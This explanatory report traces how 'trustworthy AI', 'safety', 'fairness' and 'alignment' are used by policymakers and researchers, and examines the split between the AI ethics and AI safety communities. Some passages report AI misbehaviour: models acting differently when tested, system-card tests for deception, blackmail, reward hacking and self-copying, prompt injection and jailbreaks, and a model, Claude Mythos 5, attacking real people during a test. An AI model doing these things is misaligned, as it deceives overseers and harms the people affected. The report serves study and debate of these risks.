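| Effects on society and the environment | Societal and environmental well-being | No item of its own |

The European and NIST lists both include all the older strands, but neither includes alignment. The closest European requirement is human oversight. The closest NIST term is "valid", which means someone has confirmed that a system meets the requirements of its intended use. Under "safe", NIST also recommends being able to shut down or modify a system that departs from what people intended.

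Both lists assume that people can tell whether a system does what they intended. NIST suggests ongoing testing or monitoring, which may not work on a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Validity also depends on who states the intended use. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was valid for predicting costs but not for finding the sickest patients.

NIST acknowledges that its characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict, and that measuring a trade-off isn't enough to resolve it. Its definitions also don't match researchers' usage very well. For example, mechanistic interpretability is a kind of explainability under NIST's definitions, because NIST defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in context.

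Stix questions the word "trustworthy." People rely on the tests an airplane has passed and on the people who ran them, and don't usually call the airplane trustworthy. Calling an AI system trustworthy suggests that it has intentions nobody can check, and could shift responsibility from the makers to the machine. Experiments on models with planted hidden behaviors have since made hidden intentions more plausible, but that is a reason to test models more rather than to trust them. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) attributes the lack of an agreed definition to the different worldviews of the people using the term, which would mean that more careful drafting won't produce one.

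### Do researchers mean what officials mean?

CSET checked whether researchers use these words the way policymakers do. It searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 keywords, nearly all from NIST's framework, and found at least one keyword in about 14% of the papers (322,209). For each keyword, the team then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021.

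| Keyword | How the 50 most cited papers used it |
|---|---|
| Reliability | More than half in NIST's sense; about a third were about using AI to make something else reliable |
| Safety | About half in NIST's sense; the rest were about using AI to make something else safer |
| Security | About half were about using AI to solve security problems; eight mentioned security only in passing |
| Bias | Nearly two-thirds in a technical sense; about a third were about racial or gender bias |
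| Privacy | Nearly all in NIST's sense |
| Accountability | In NIST's sense, but most studied the idea and didn't propose a way to achieve it |

A paper on detecting whether construction workers are wearing safety helmets would count as a "safety" paper, for example. "Bias" is even more misleading, because it also means a number that a neural network adds in its calculations. CSET's summary describes researchers as evenly split between the technical and social meanings of "bias", but almost twice as many of the papers CSET read used the technical meaning as the social one. Counting all of those papers as fairness research would give roughly three times the right number.

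None of the 11 leading AI conferences that CSET checked mentioned fairness in their calls for papers in 2019, but seven did in 2021. The number that mentioned safety rose from none to two over the same period. The study's keywords don't include "alignment", so it can't show how much alignment research there was.

*Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023) reduced the problem of ambiguous words by grouping papers by how they cited one another. In 18 of the groups, at least a quarter of the papers used one of the keywords. Six of these groups were about adversarial attacks, one was about explainable AI and one was about algorithmic fairness. Of the ten papers the 18 groups cited most, five were about adversarial examples, three about explanations and two about training models without collecting everyone's data in one place. None was about fairness. The paper that introduced LIME ranked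 first, and "Intriguing properties of neural networks" ranked third.

Judging by citation counts, "trustworthy AI" in the research literature was largely about attacks and explanations. Citation counts favor large fields that cite themselves heavily, so this doesn't mean that fairness research mattered less. Across all of science, "reliability" turned up in 15,103 groups of papers, compared with 958 for "fairness". Almost any engineer may claim that a method is reliable, whereas fairness is a more specialized topic.

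Policymakers emphasized different terms from researchers. In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) compared the research papers with ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the UK and the US. Six terms appeared consistently in the policy documents: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The three most common keywords in research (reliability, robustness and safety) weren't among them. Accountability, one of the most common terms in the policy documents, was the least common in the research papers.

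The three authors conclude that the definitions differ but don't seriously conflict. That seems right, but the differences in emphasis matter. Australia and the UK want people to be able to challenge an AI system's decision, and Australia also mentions compensation. Canada makes a named senior official responsible for each automated system its government uses. Researchers can't provide any of this by improving a model, which may be why so few of them write about it.

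### Trustworthiness at the ethics conferences

One would expect to find research on accountability at FAccT and AIES, the two main AI ethics conferences. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched their proceedings from 2018 to 2025 for the word "trustworthiness", except for the 2025 AIES papers, which weren't out yet. They found 241 papers and kept the 43 that did more than mention the idea. One of the reviewers was Roel Dobbe, who, with Raji, had criticized *Concrete Problems*.

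Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers, more than any other term in the international standard used for comparison. Accountability and explainability came next, with 12. Only four papers mentioned robustness, and only three each mentioned safety and reliability, so the ethics conferences' priorities were much closer to policymakers' than to those of AI researchers in general.

Mehrotra and colleagues' own counts don't support their complaint that research on trustworthiness is too technical and concentrates on properties such as reliability and robustness well, at least for these two conferences. They have better evidence for their criticism of how researchers measure trustworthiness. In 34 of the 43 papers, they found no explicit attempt to verify or validate it, and most of the other nine relied on surveys. Researchers often measured trust instead, for instance by asking people how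 they felt about a system or checking whether they followed its advice. A persuasive chatbot that gave bad advice could score well on such a measure.

The review leaves out papers that never use the word "trustworthiness". An audit of a face recognition system, for example, can reveal a lot about whether the system deserves trust without using the word. The 43 papers are therefore a better guide to how these researchers discuss trustworthiness than to how much they have learned about it.

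### Institutes for advanced models

In November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park, near London, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute whose main purpose was to test the most advanced models. The British government said its institute would examine risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. For a while, then, "safety" officially covered the concerns of both the AI ethics and AI safety communities.

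In February 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It was to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Alignment research remained part of this narrower remit. In July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million international fund for alignment research, and its researchers later investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a test.

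The US changed its wording at about the same time. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with the American institute's outside partners, and had added a goal of reducing "ideological bias". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to CIO Dive, he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

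Much of the testing was supposed to continue. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that the center would still evaluate systems for safety problems and vulnerabilities. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the center would stay within NIST and be the industry's main contact in the government. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) lists the center's priorities as "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, along with foreign influence through other countries' AI systems. The British and American institutes had ended up with similar priorities, which did not include fairness.

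The American center soon got a third name. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to the executive branch's documents other than statutes. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that it defines the new term by the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. That definition would include COMPAS and is far broader than what Bostrom meant by "superintelligence", so a search of federal documents for the word will now return many that have nothing to do with his concerns.

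The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November 2026 its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about its independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Without published research, it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the original testing continues.

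### What NIST dropped and what it kept

NIST's framework has changed less than the names have. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to a note in the framework's online version. In 2026 NIST was still working on the revision and offering the 2023 text. The revision may remove parts of the section on fairness, because that section discusses discrimination and existing disparities.

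NIST kept using the phrase "trustworthy AI" after the change of government. In April 2026 it published a plan for guidance on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure", according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. Officials also used "alignment" in their own sense. In slides from March, NIST (2026) lists evaluating Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points" among its tasks.

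In May 2026 NIST renamed the institute's group of partners, which had started with more than 280 organizations, the NIST AI Consortium. It now focuses on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting American AI technology, but NIST says it will continue some of its previous work, and it is restarting its group on chemical and biological security. Another group, with "Bias Effects" in its name, works with an intelligence research agency on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. NIST is helping to study misinformation even though it has been instructed to delete references to it from the framework.

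The EU kept the older terms and added newer ones beside them. Stix found that the duties that the EU's proposed AI Act set for high-risk uses, such as hiring, closely matched the seven requirements of 2019. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 has companies assess the most capable general-purpose models for other risks, including loss of control. This division makes sense because a hiring tool and an advanced chatbot can fail in different ways, but its weakness is that an employer can use the chatbot as a hiring tool.

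### From model cards to system cards

Companies' own documents show the same regrouping. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed "model cards" at the FAT\* conference. A model card is a one- to two-page document explaining what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people, so each card in effect included a small fairness audit. Their example, for a program that detects smiles, reported error rates by age and gender.

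In March 2023 OpenAI published a "system card" of about 60 pages for GPT-4. A system card covers a model and the safeguards around it. This one discussed bias, privacy, weapons, hacking, and a test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. The Alignment Research Center, which also did the work on backdoors, ran that test.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was about 120 pages. Roughly 30 were about alignment, including tests for deception and blackmail, and reward hacking had a separate section. Bias took up only a page or two. Much of the rest was about whether the models could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

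These documents still covered robustness, mostly through tests of jailbreaks and of "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Both are forms of the old problem of inputs chosen to make a model fail, which became more urgent once models could act on a user's behalf. Interpretability had become a tool for checking alignment, as in Anthropic's work on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizes that it is being tested. The documents contained little that would help a loan applicant find out why a bank had refused her.

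Fairness shrank the most, at least as a share of the document. Page counts are an imperfect measure, since a company can report a bias test in a single number, while describing an attempt at blackmail takes several paragraphs. Still, the bias tests were fairly basic. One that Anthropic used, the Bias Benchmark for QA, describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. Without more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. Leading models now get nearly all such questions right, but Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments are a reason not to rely on simple tests.

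NIST may influence what future cards contain. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST released draft templates for public documentation of AI systems in July 2026. NIST plans to take more public comment and then submit a final version to a standards organization. Fairness researchers could use the process to ask for results broken down by group, as Mitchell and colleagues did in 2019.

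## How divided are AI ethics and AI safety researchers, and over what?

Recent system cards have long sections on deception and short ones on bias. Some in the AI ethics community had been warning about this kind of shift for years. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people AI is already harming. Those in the AI safety community mostly reply that society can deal with both present harms and the risk of extinction.

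### "Stochastic Parrots" and the letters of 2023

In 2020, people at Google were asking Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the company's ethical AI team, what to consider when building large language models. Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, for a paper she could send them, and the two ended up writing one with Mitchell and others.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" objects to building ever-larger language models. Training them takes a lot of energy, and the people who suffer most from climate change often don't benefit from the models. The training text is too large for anyone to check and comes mostly from the web, where some groups write far more than others. A model strings together likely sequences of words, but readers assume that somebody meant them. Building larger models also takes up research effort that could go into other approaches.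 The objections about energy and data don't depend on what the models can do, which is now far more than the word "parrot" suggests.

Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, describes a video meeting in November 2020 in which Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru set conditions for doing so. Google said it then accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it fired her. Google fired Mitchell the following February, and the paper came out at FAccT in March 2021.

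The quarrel with the AI safety community became much more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Elon Musk signed it, but Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not. Eliezer Yudkowsky went much further in *Time*, writing that the danger might require destroying a rogue data center in an airstrike.

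The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI is risky. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors rejected the letter within days. They said it focused on fears of imaginary digital minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 poll, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

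The journal *Nature* responded to this with an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes the resulting atmosphere as "divisive and sometimes unhealthy". Many people called the division a schism, but Bender objected to that word in 2023 because it implies that the two groups had once been one. She was right about the history, since they had little to do with each other in 2015.

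### The distraction argument

The main complaint about talk of extinction has roughly this form:

1. Public attention, research money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes up some of what would otherwise go to present harms.
3. Present harms are certain and fall mostly on people with little power, while extinction is speculative.
4. People should therefore talk less about extinction and more about present harms.

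In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) attribute a version of this argument to "Stochastic Parrots". That paper is about the size of language models, not extinction, but it makes a similar point about wasted research effort. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had already argued in *Nature* in 2016 that misplaced fears about AI could divert resources. An expert interviewed before ChatGPT came out, for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, thought that disasters involving superhuman AI were easy to talk about because they make vivid stories, which doesn't mean they are the greatest risk.

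Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, makes a moral version of the argument. In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she worries that waiting for a threat to "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that threats to everyone else don't matter yet. That is a good objection to anyone who wants to wait. But people who fear extinction don't usually oppose action on present harms, and extinction would kill the poor as well as the rich, so her objection still depends on the second premise.

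Gebru has focused on who funds AI safety research. In a 2022 *WIRED* article she criticized effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many of these funders. She later wrote a paper with the philosopher Émile Torres that traced the pursuit of human-level AI to the eugenics movement. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says that eugenics was her main interest in the project. The paper uses the acronym TESCREAL for the movements it covers because people like Nick Bostrom belonged to several of them, and listing them all each time was unmanageable.

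This history may help explain why some people want to build such systems. It can't show whether anyone could control them, since an idea can have an ugly origin and still be correct. Besides, Hinton and Bengio came to their worries from mainstream machine learning.

The third premise is probably the crux. Hardly anyone would call the subject a distraction if everyone agreed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everybody, but time spent on it would be wasted if the chance were practically zero. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average. Critics can answer that nobody knows whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, and that multiplying a made-up probability by a huge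 number can justify almost anything.

Experts also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety worried least about catastrophe. The arguments may persuade people who learn about them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about them. The survey data are consistent with both explanations.

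*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers the distraction argument, one of the popular cases against taking existential risk seriously. The argument is odd because even a sound version would show only that people should talk about the risk less, not that the risk is small.

### Do warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms?

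The second premise is about cause and effect, so researchers can test parts of it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the US and the rest in the UK. Some participants read five headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

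The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, repeated parts of the other two.

| Rating | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause a catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |
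| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The two political scientists had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the fact that, with so many tests, some would look true by chance. After the correction, only the increase in the top row was statistically significant in both experiments. The drop of 0.42 fits the distraction argument, but it narrowly missed significance, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

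This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people dismiss present harms. It is much weaker evidence about funding and legislation. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a foundation has to divide its budget between them. The experiments also measured opinions right after people read the headlines, whereas critics are worried about the effect of years of coverage.

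*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cited the study and concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful. In the University of Zurich's announcement, she said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

Warnings about extinction may also be too weak to distract many people from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings haven't led to sustained public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. People who fear extinction may therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

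There is no obvious sign that the AI ethics community lost funding or policy attention after the 2023 letters. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its largest earlier grant to the group. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to Gebru's new organization, the Distributed AI Research Institute. But nobody knows what these groups would have received without the letters. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risks mainly covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the other covered democracy, civil rights and fairness.

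The larger losses came in 2025, when American officials cut grants and deleted "AI fairness" from official agreements. Talk of extinction doesn't explain these losses very well, since the officials opposed diversity programs and deleted "AI safety" too.

The distraction argument is more convincing about researchers than about the public. A student can write only one dissertation, and Open Philanthropy openly tried to influence what young researchers worked on. Some of them might otherwise have studied fairness. Nobody has measured how many, and the SafeML figures suggest that alignment researchers more often came from work on adversarial examples than on fairness.

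### Too vague to build?

Safety researchers complain in turn that engineers need requirements they can build and test, while much AI ethics research criticizes whole institutions and asks for things like "justice" or "inclusivity", which a programmer can't do much with when training a model. Roytburg and Miller call this complaint the scoping argument.

This describes some papers accurately, but not fairness research as a whole. Chouldechova's formula is as precise as anything in alignment, and the team that studied the hospital software identified the mistake in the software's objective and tested a replacement. Alignment researchers also struggle with vague goals, since "human values" is no easier to put into code than "justice".

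The scoping argument also assumes that engineers should do the fixing. Lawyers and voters can act on some recommendations that engineers can't, such as not using a risk score at all.

### Do the two concerns share causes?

Some people in both communities think their dispute obscures a common problem. Companies profit from capable systems, so they have reasons to release models before anyone understands them well. Outsiders can rarely inspect the models, and people who are harmed often can't hold anyone responsible. The same conditions can produce both a biased hiring tool and an AI agent that attacks strangers' computers. If so, disclosure rules, independent testing and legal liability should reduce both risks. Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued that a catastrophe could also build up gradually as many smaller harms weaken society, which would make present harms part of the existential risk.

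Roytburg and Miller add that the two communities work on parallel problems. Ethics researchers study transparency and accountability, while safety researchers study interpretability and scalable oversight. The parallel is loose, though, because transparency serves the people a decision affects, while interpretability mostly serves developers.

The two researchers also count "broad support" for the pause proposed in 2023 as common ground, which overlooks the response from Gebru and Bender. People can agree that companies are moving too fast and still disagree about what to do. Someone who fears losing control of AI may want a few closely watched companies to build it, but people who think those companies are the problem will see that as rewarding them.

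### Counting collaborations

Arguments and open letters come from a few well-known people. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the two groups of researchers are. They gathered 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences: four in machine learning, five in language processing, and FAccT, AIES and SaTML.

They made lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and kept papers that contained at least one. They then had a language model remove papers that weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety (2,874 papers), one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics (2,959), and one with both as mixed (609). They scored authors the same way, using the keywords in all their papers. They also drew a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

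Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. Suppose a small network has ten links. Five join two safety authors, three join two ethics authors, and two join a safety author to an ethics author. Then

$$\text{homophily}=\frac{5+3}{10}=80\%$$

Seven of the ten links involve a safety author, and five of those (71%) stay within the group. Five links involve an ethics author, and three of those (60%) stay within the group. Both figures are below the overall 80% because each cross-group link counts in both groups' figures but only once in the overall figure.

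In the real network, homophily (the share of links joining authors in the same group) was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. If authors had chosen collaborators regardless of group, about half the links would still have been within a group, because the two groups had similar numbers of links. The 83.1% figure therefore shows separation, but 50% is a better baseline for it than zero.

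### Problems with the 83.1%

Roytburg and Miller classify 2,328 of the 4,564 repeat authors (51%) as mixed, which doesn't fit well with their claim that work across the divide is rare. They also say the 83.1% homophily figure covers authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which can't be correct. Someone who has written only safety papers can't have written a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers, because that paper would have to be both. Homophily among exclusive authors would therefore always be 100%. The calculation must have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other, presumably the side with more of their keywords.

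Another problem is that writing a paper together makes two authors look more alike. If each has two papers, including a joint safety paper, that paper supplies half the evidence about each of them. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also removes the similarity that joint papers create, so it doesn't correct for this effect. A better test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they didn't write together.

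Their second network mostly avoids this problem. It links papers that share an author, and an author can easily write one paper on safety and another on ethics. Homophily in this network was lower, at 71.2%. For safety papers it was only 46.5%, so more than half of their links led to papers outside that group. That is hard to reconcile with the "deeply insular structure" the abstract describes.

Much of the result also depends on the choice of keywords. "Interpretability", "explainability" and "AI robustness" are on the safety list, while "transparency" and "trustworthy AI" are on the ethics list. A paper about explaining loan refusals could fall on either side, depending on its wording. Many researchers who work on explanations or adversarial examples are not particularly interested in extinction. The study may therefore partly measure how separate fairness is from the other older strands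 of trustworthy machine learning.

Some keywords are so common that they can make the two fields look less divided instead. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, so a fairness paper that mentions validation in its abstract can count as mixed. In a check on papers labeled by hand, the safety keywords matched 41.3% of unrelated papers and the ethics keywords matched 56%. The language model seems to have removed most of these unrelated papers, since its output matched human annotators' judgments on more than 90% of a sample of 120 decisions. But it was used only to select which papers to keep, and the keywords still determined their labels.

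### Do a few people hold the groups together?

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the groups depends on a few people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, then counted how many of those chains passed through the best-connected authors. They compared the result with those from two altered networks, one with the safety and ethics labels shuffled and the other with the links rearranged but each author's number of links unchanged.

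| | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rearranged links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Chains through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The top 1%, about 46 people, have a 58.0% share. When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled at random, the share is still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, as happens in many fields. The difference of about five percentage points is statistically significant but small.

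Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the top 1% figure to zero, both with the original labels and with shuffled ones. The two researchers present the first result as a sign of fragility and suggest that losing a few central people would cut safety off from ethics, but the loss would apparently do similar damage to a network with no such division.

According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the groups. That figure seems to come from the table on authors, where the top 5% account for 88.1%, so anyone quoting it should probably say "authors" rather than "papers".

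The distances between people are also mixed evidence of a schism. Within five links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, which supports the idea of a gap. But the share was 23.6% among pairs of safety authors and only 15.0% among pairs of ethics authors, so a typical ethics author was slightly closer to a safety author than to another ethics author. Ethics researchers may simply be more scattered, since they come from law, philosophy and the social sciences as well as computer science.

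The study provides decent evidence that safety and ethics researchers work together less than they would by chance, but the size of the gap is much less certain. The study also can't show how much they read one another's work, because it doesn't count citations, and it leaves out the preprints and forums where much alignment research appears.

### Two studies that found one field

Other researchers have counted similar papers without finding a divide, mainly because they defined the subject differently. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched for work from 1985 to 2019. They treated AI ethics as a branch of AI safety and sorted the technical work into DeepMind's categories, placing fairness under specification and explainability under assurance. They found rapid growth since 2015, with interpretability and explainability contributing the most. There were still very few papers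 on reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system).

A study that classifies all of this work as safety research can't be used to measure a gap between safety and ethics, but one of its tables contains weak evidence of a gap. None of the five journals that published the most technical safety papers was among the five that published the most AI ethics papers. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical safety papers, and *AI and Society* was among the top five for ethics.

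Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers found by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail on slightly corrupted data. The smallest was about undesirable behavior, which included systems that tamper with their own rewards and the few papers that discuss extinction directly. They conclude that AI safety covers much more than extinction risk, and worry that equating the two will drive away people who care about safety but doubt predictions of catastrophe.

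This result depends partly on how they searched. They looked for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", so a method for classifying noisy data could qualify if its authors gave safety as a motive. As they acknowledge, they also left out most preprints and forums such as LessWrong, where people who worry about extinction often publish. Their review is good evidence that many researchers do safety work without thinking about extinction, but not of what the AI safety community, as a social group, cares about.

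| | Juric and colleagues | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1985 to 2019 | Up to November 2023 | 2020 to 2025 |
| Fairness | Part of safety | No search term of its own | Ethics |
| Explainability | Part of safety | Part of safety | Safety, though "transparency" is ethics |
| Robustness | Part of safety | Part of safety | Safety |
| Main conclusion | A fast-growing field | A broad field, mostly about practical problems | Two separate communities |

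All three put robustness under safety. They disagree mainly about fairness, the strand that also had its own conference and its own funders.

### The factions in late 2026

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) divided the debate into people worried about the far future, people worried about present problems, and people concerned with business or national security. By September 2026, McQue was describing "a range of competing voices and ideologies" instead of two opposing sides in *The AI safety debate is confusing*. The debate now extended beyond researchers, and the people pictured with her guide included Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, as well as Gebru, Hinton and Dario Amodei.

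That month Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television host Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Several writers answered this and similar warnings. Lennard (2026) said in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people offered a choice between doom and salvation were being asked to ignore data centers and the use of AI in war. Albergotti (2026) was more worried in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* about damage to the economy and society.

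Others thought the warnings were advertising. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) pointed out that talk of extinction hasn't hurt business, since a machine that could end the world also sounds worth a huge investment. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story the industry had imposed.

The sales argument fits some company leaders better than it fits the people who warned first. Yudkowsky had been making his case since the early 2000s with no product to sell, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. A pause in training would also hurt sales. A danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it to attract investors.

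Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, doesn't fit neatly into either camp. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he called the extinction scenario absurd and said the constant focus on it had made things worse. But he also wrote that some of what Coxon said was true, and defended Coxon against people, apparently on the right, who were spreading lies about his career.

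Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award that autumn. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. She called the result "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. In November, Duran interviewed her for *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026) about the environmental damage from data centers, which she said weren't really necessary. "Stochastic Parrots" had raised the problem of energy use five years earlier.

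By then she also had to respond to news of AI agents misbehaving on real systems. A Mastodon post by Dave Moskovitz (2026) quotes her answer in a *WIRED* interview. She said that when a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so badly and whether they had the permits, not why the bridge decided to collapse.

The bridge comparison works well for deciding who should pay for the damage. It works less well for finding the fault, because some models, unlike bridges, behave differently when inspected. After Claude Mythos 5's attacks, investigators had to study the model's reasoning, but they could also ask who had left its internet access on.
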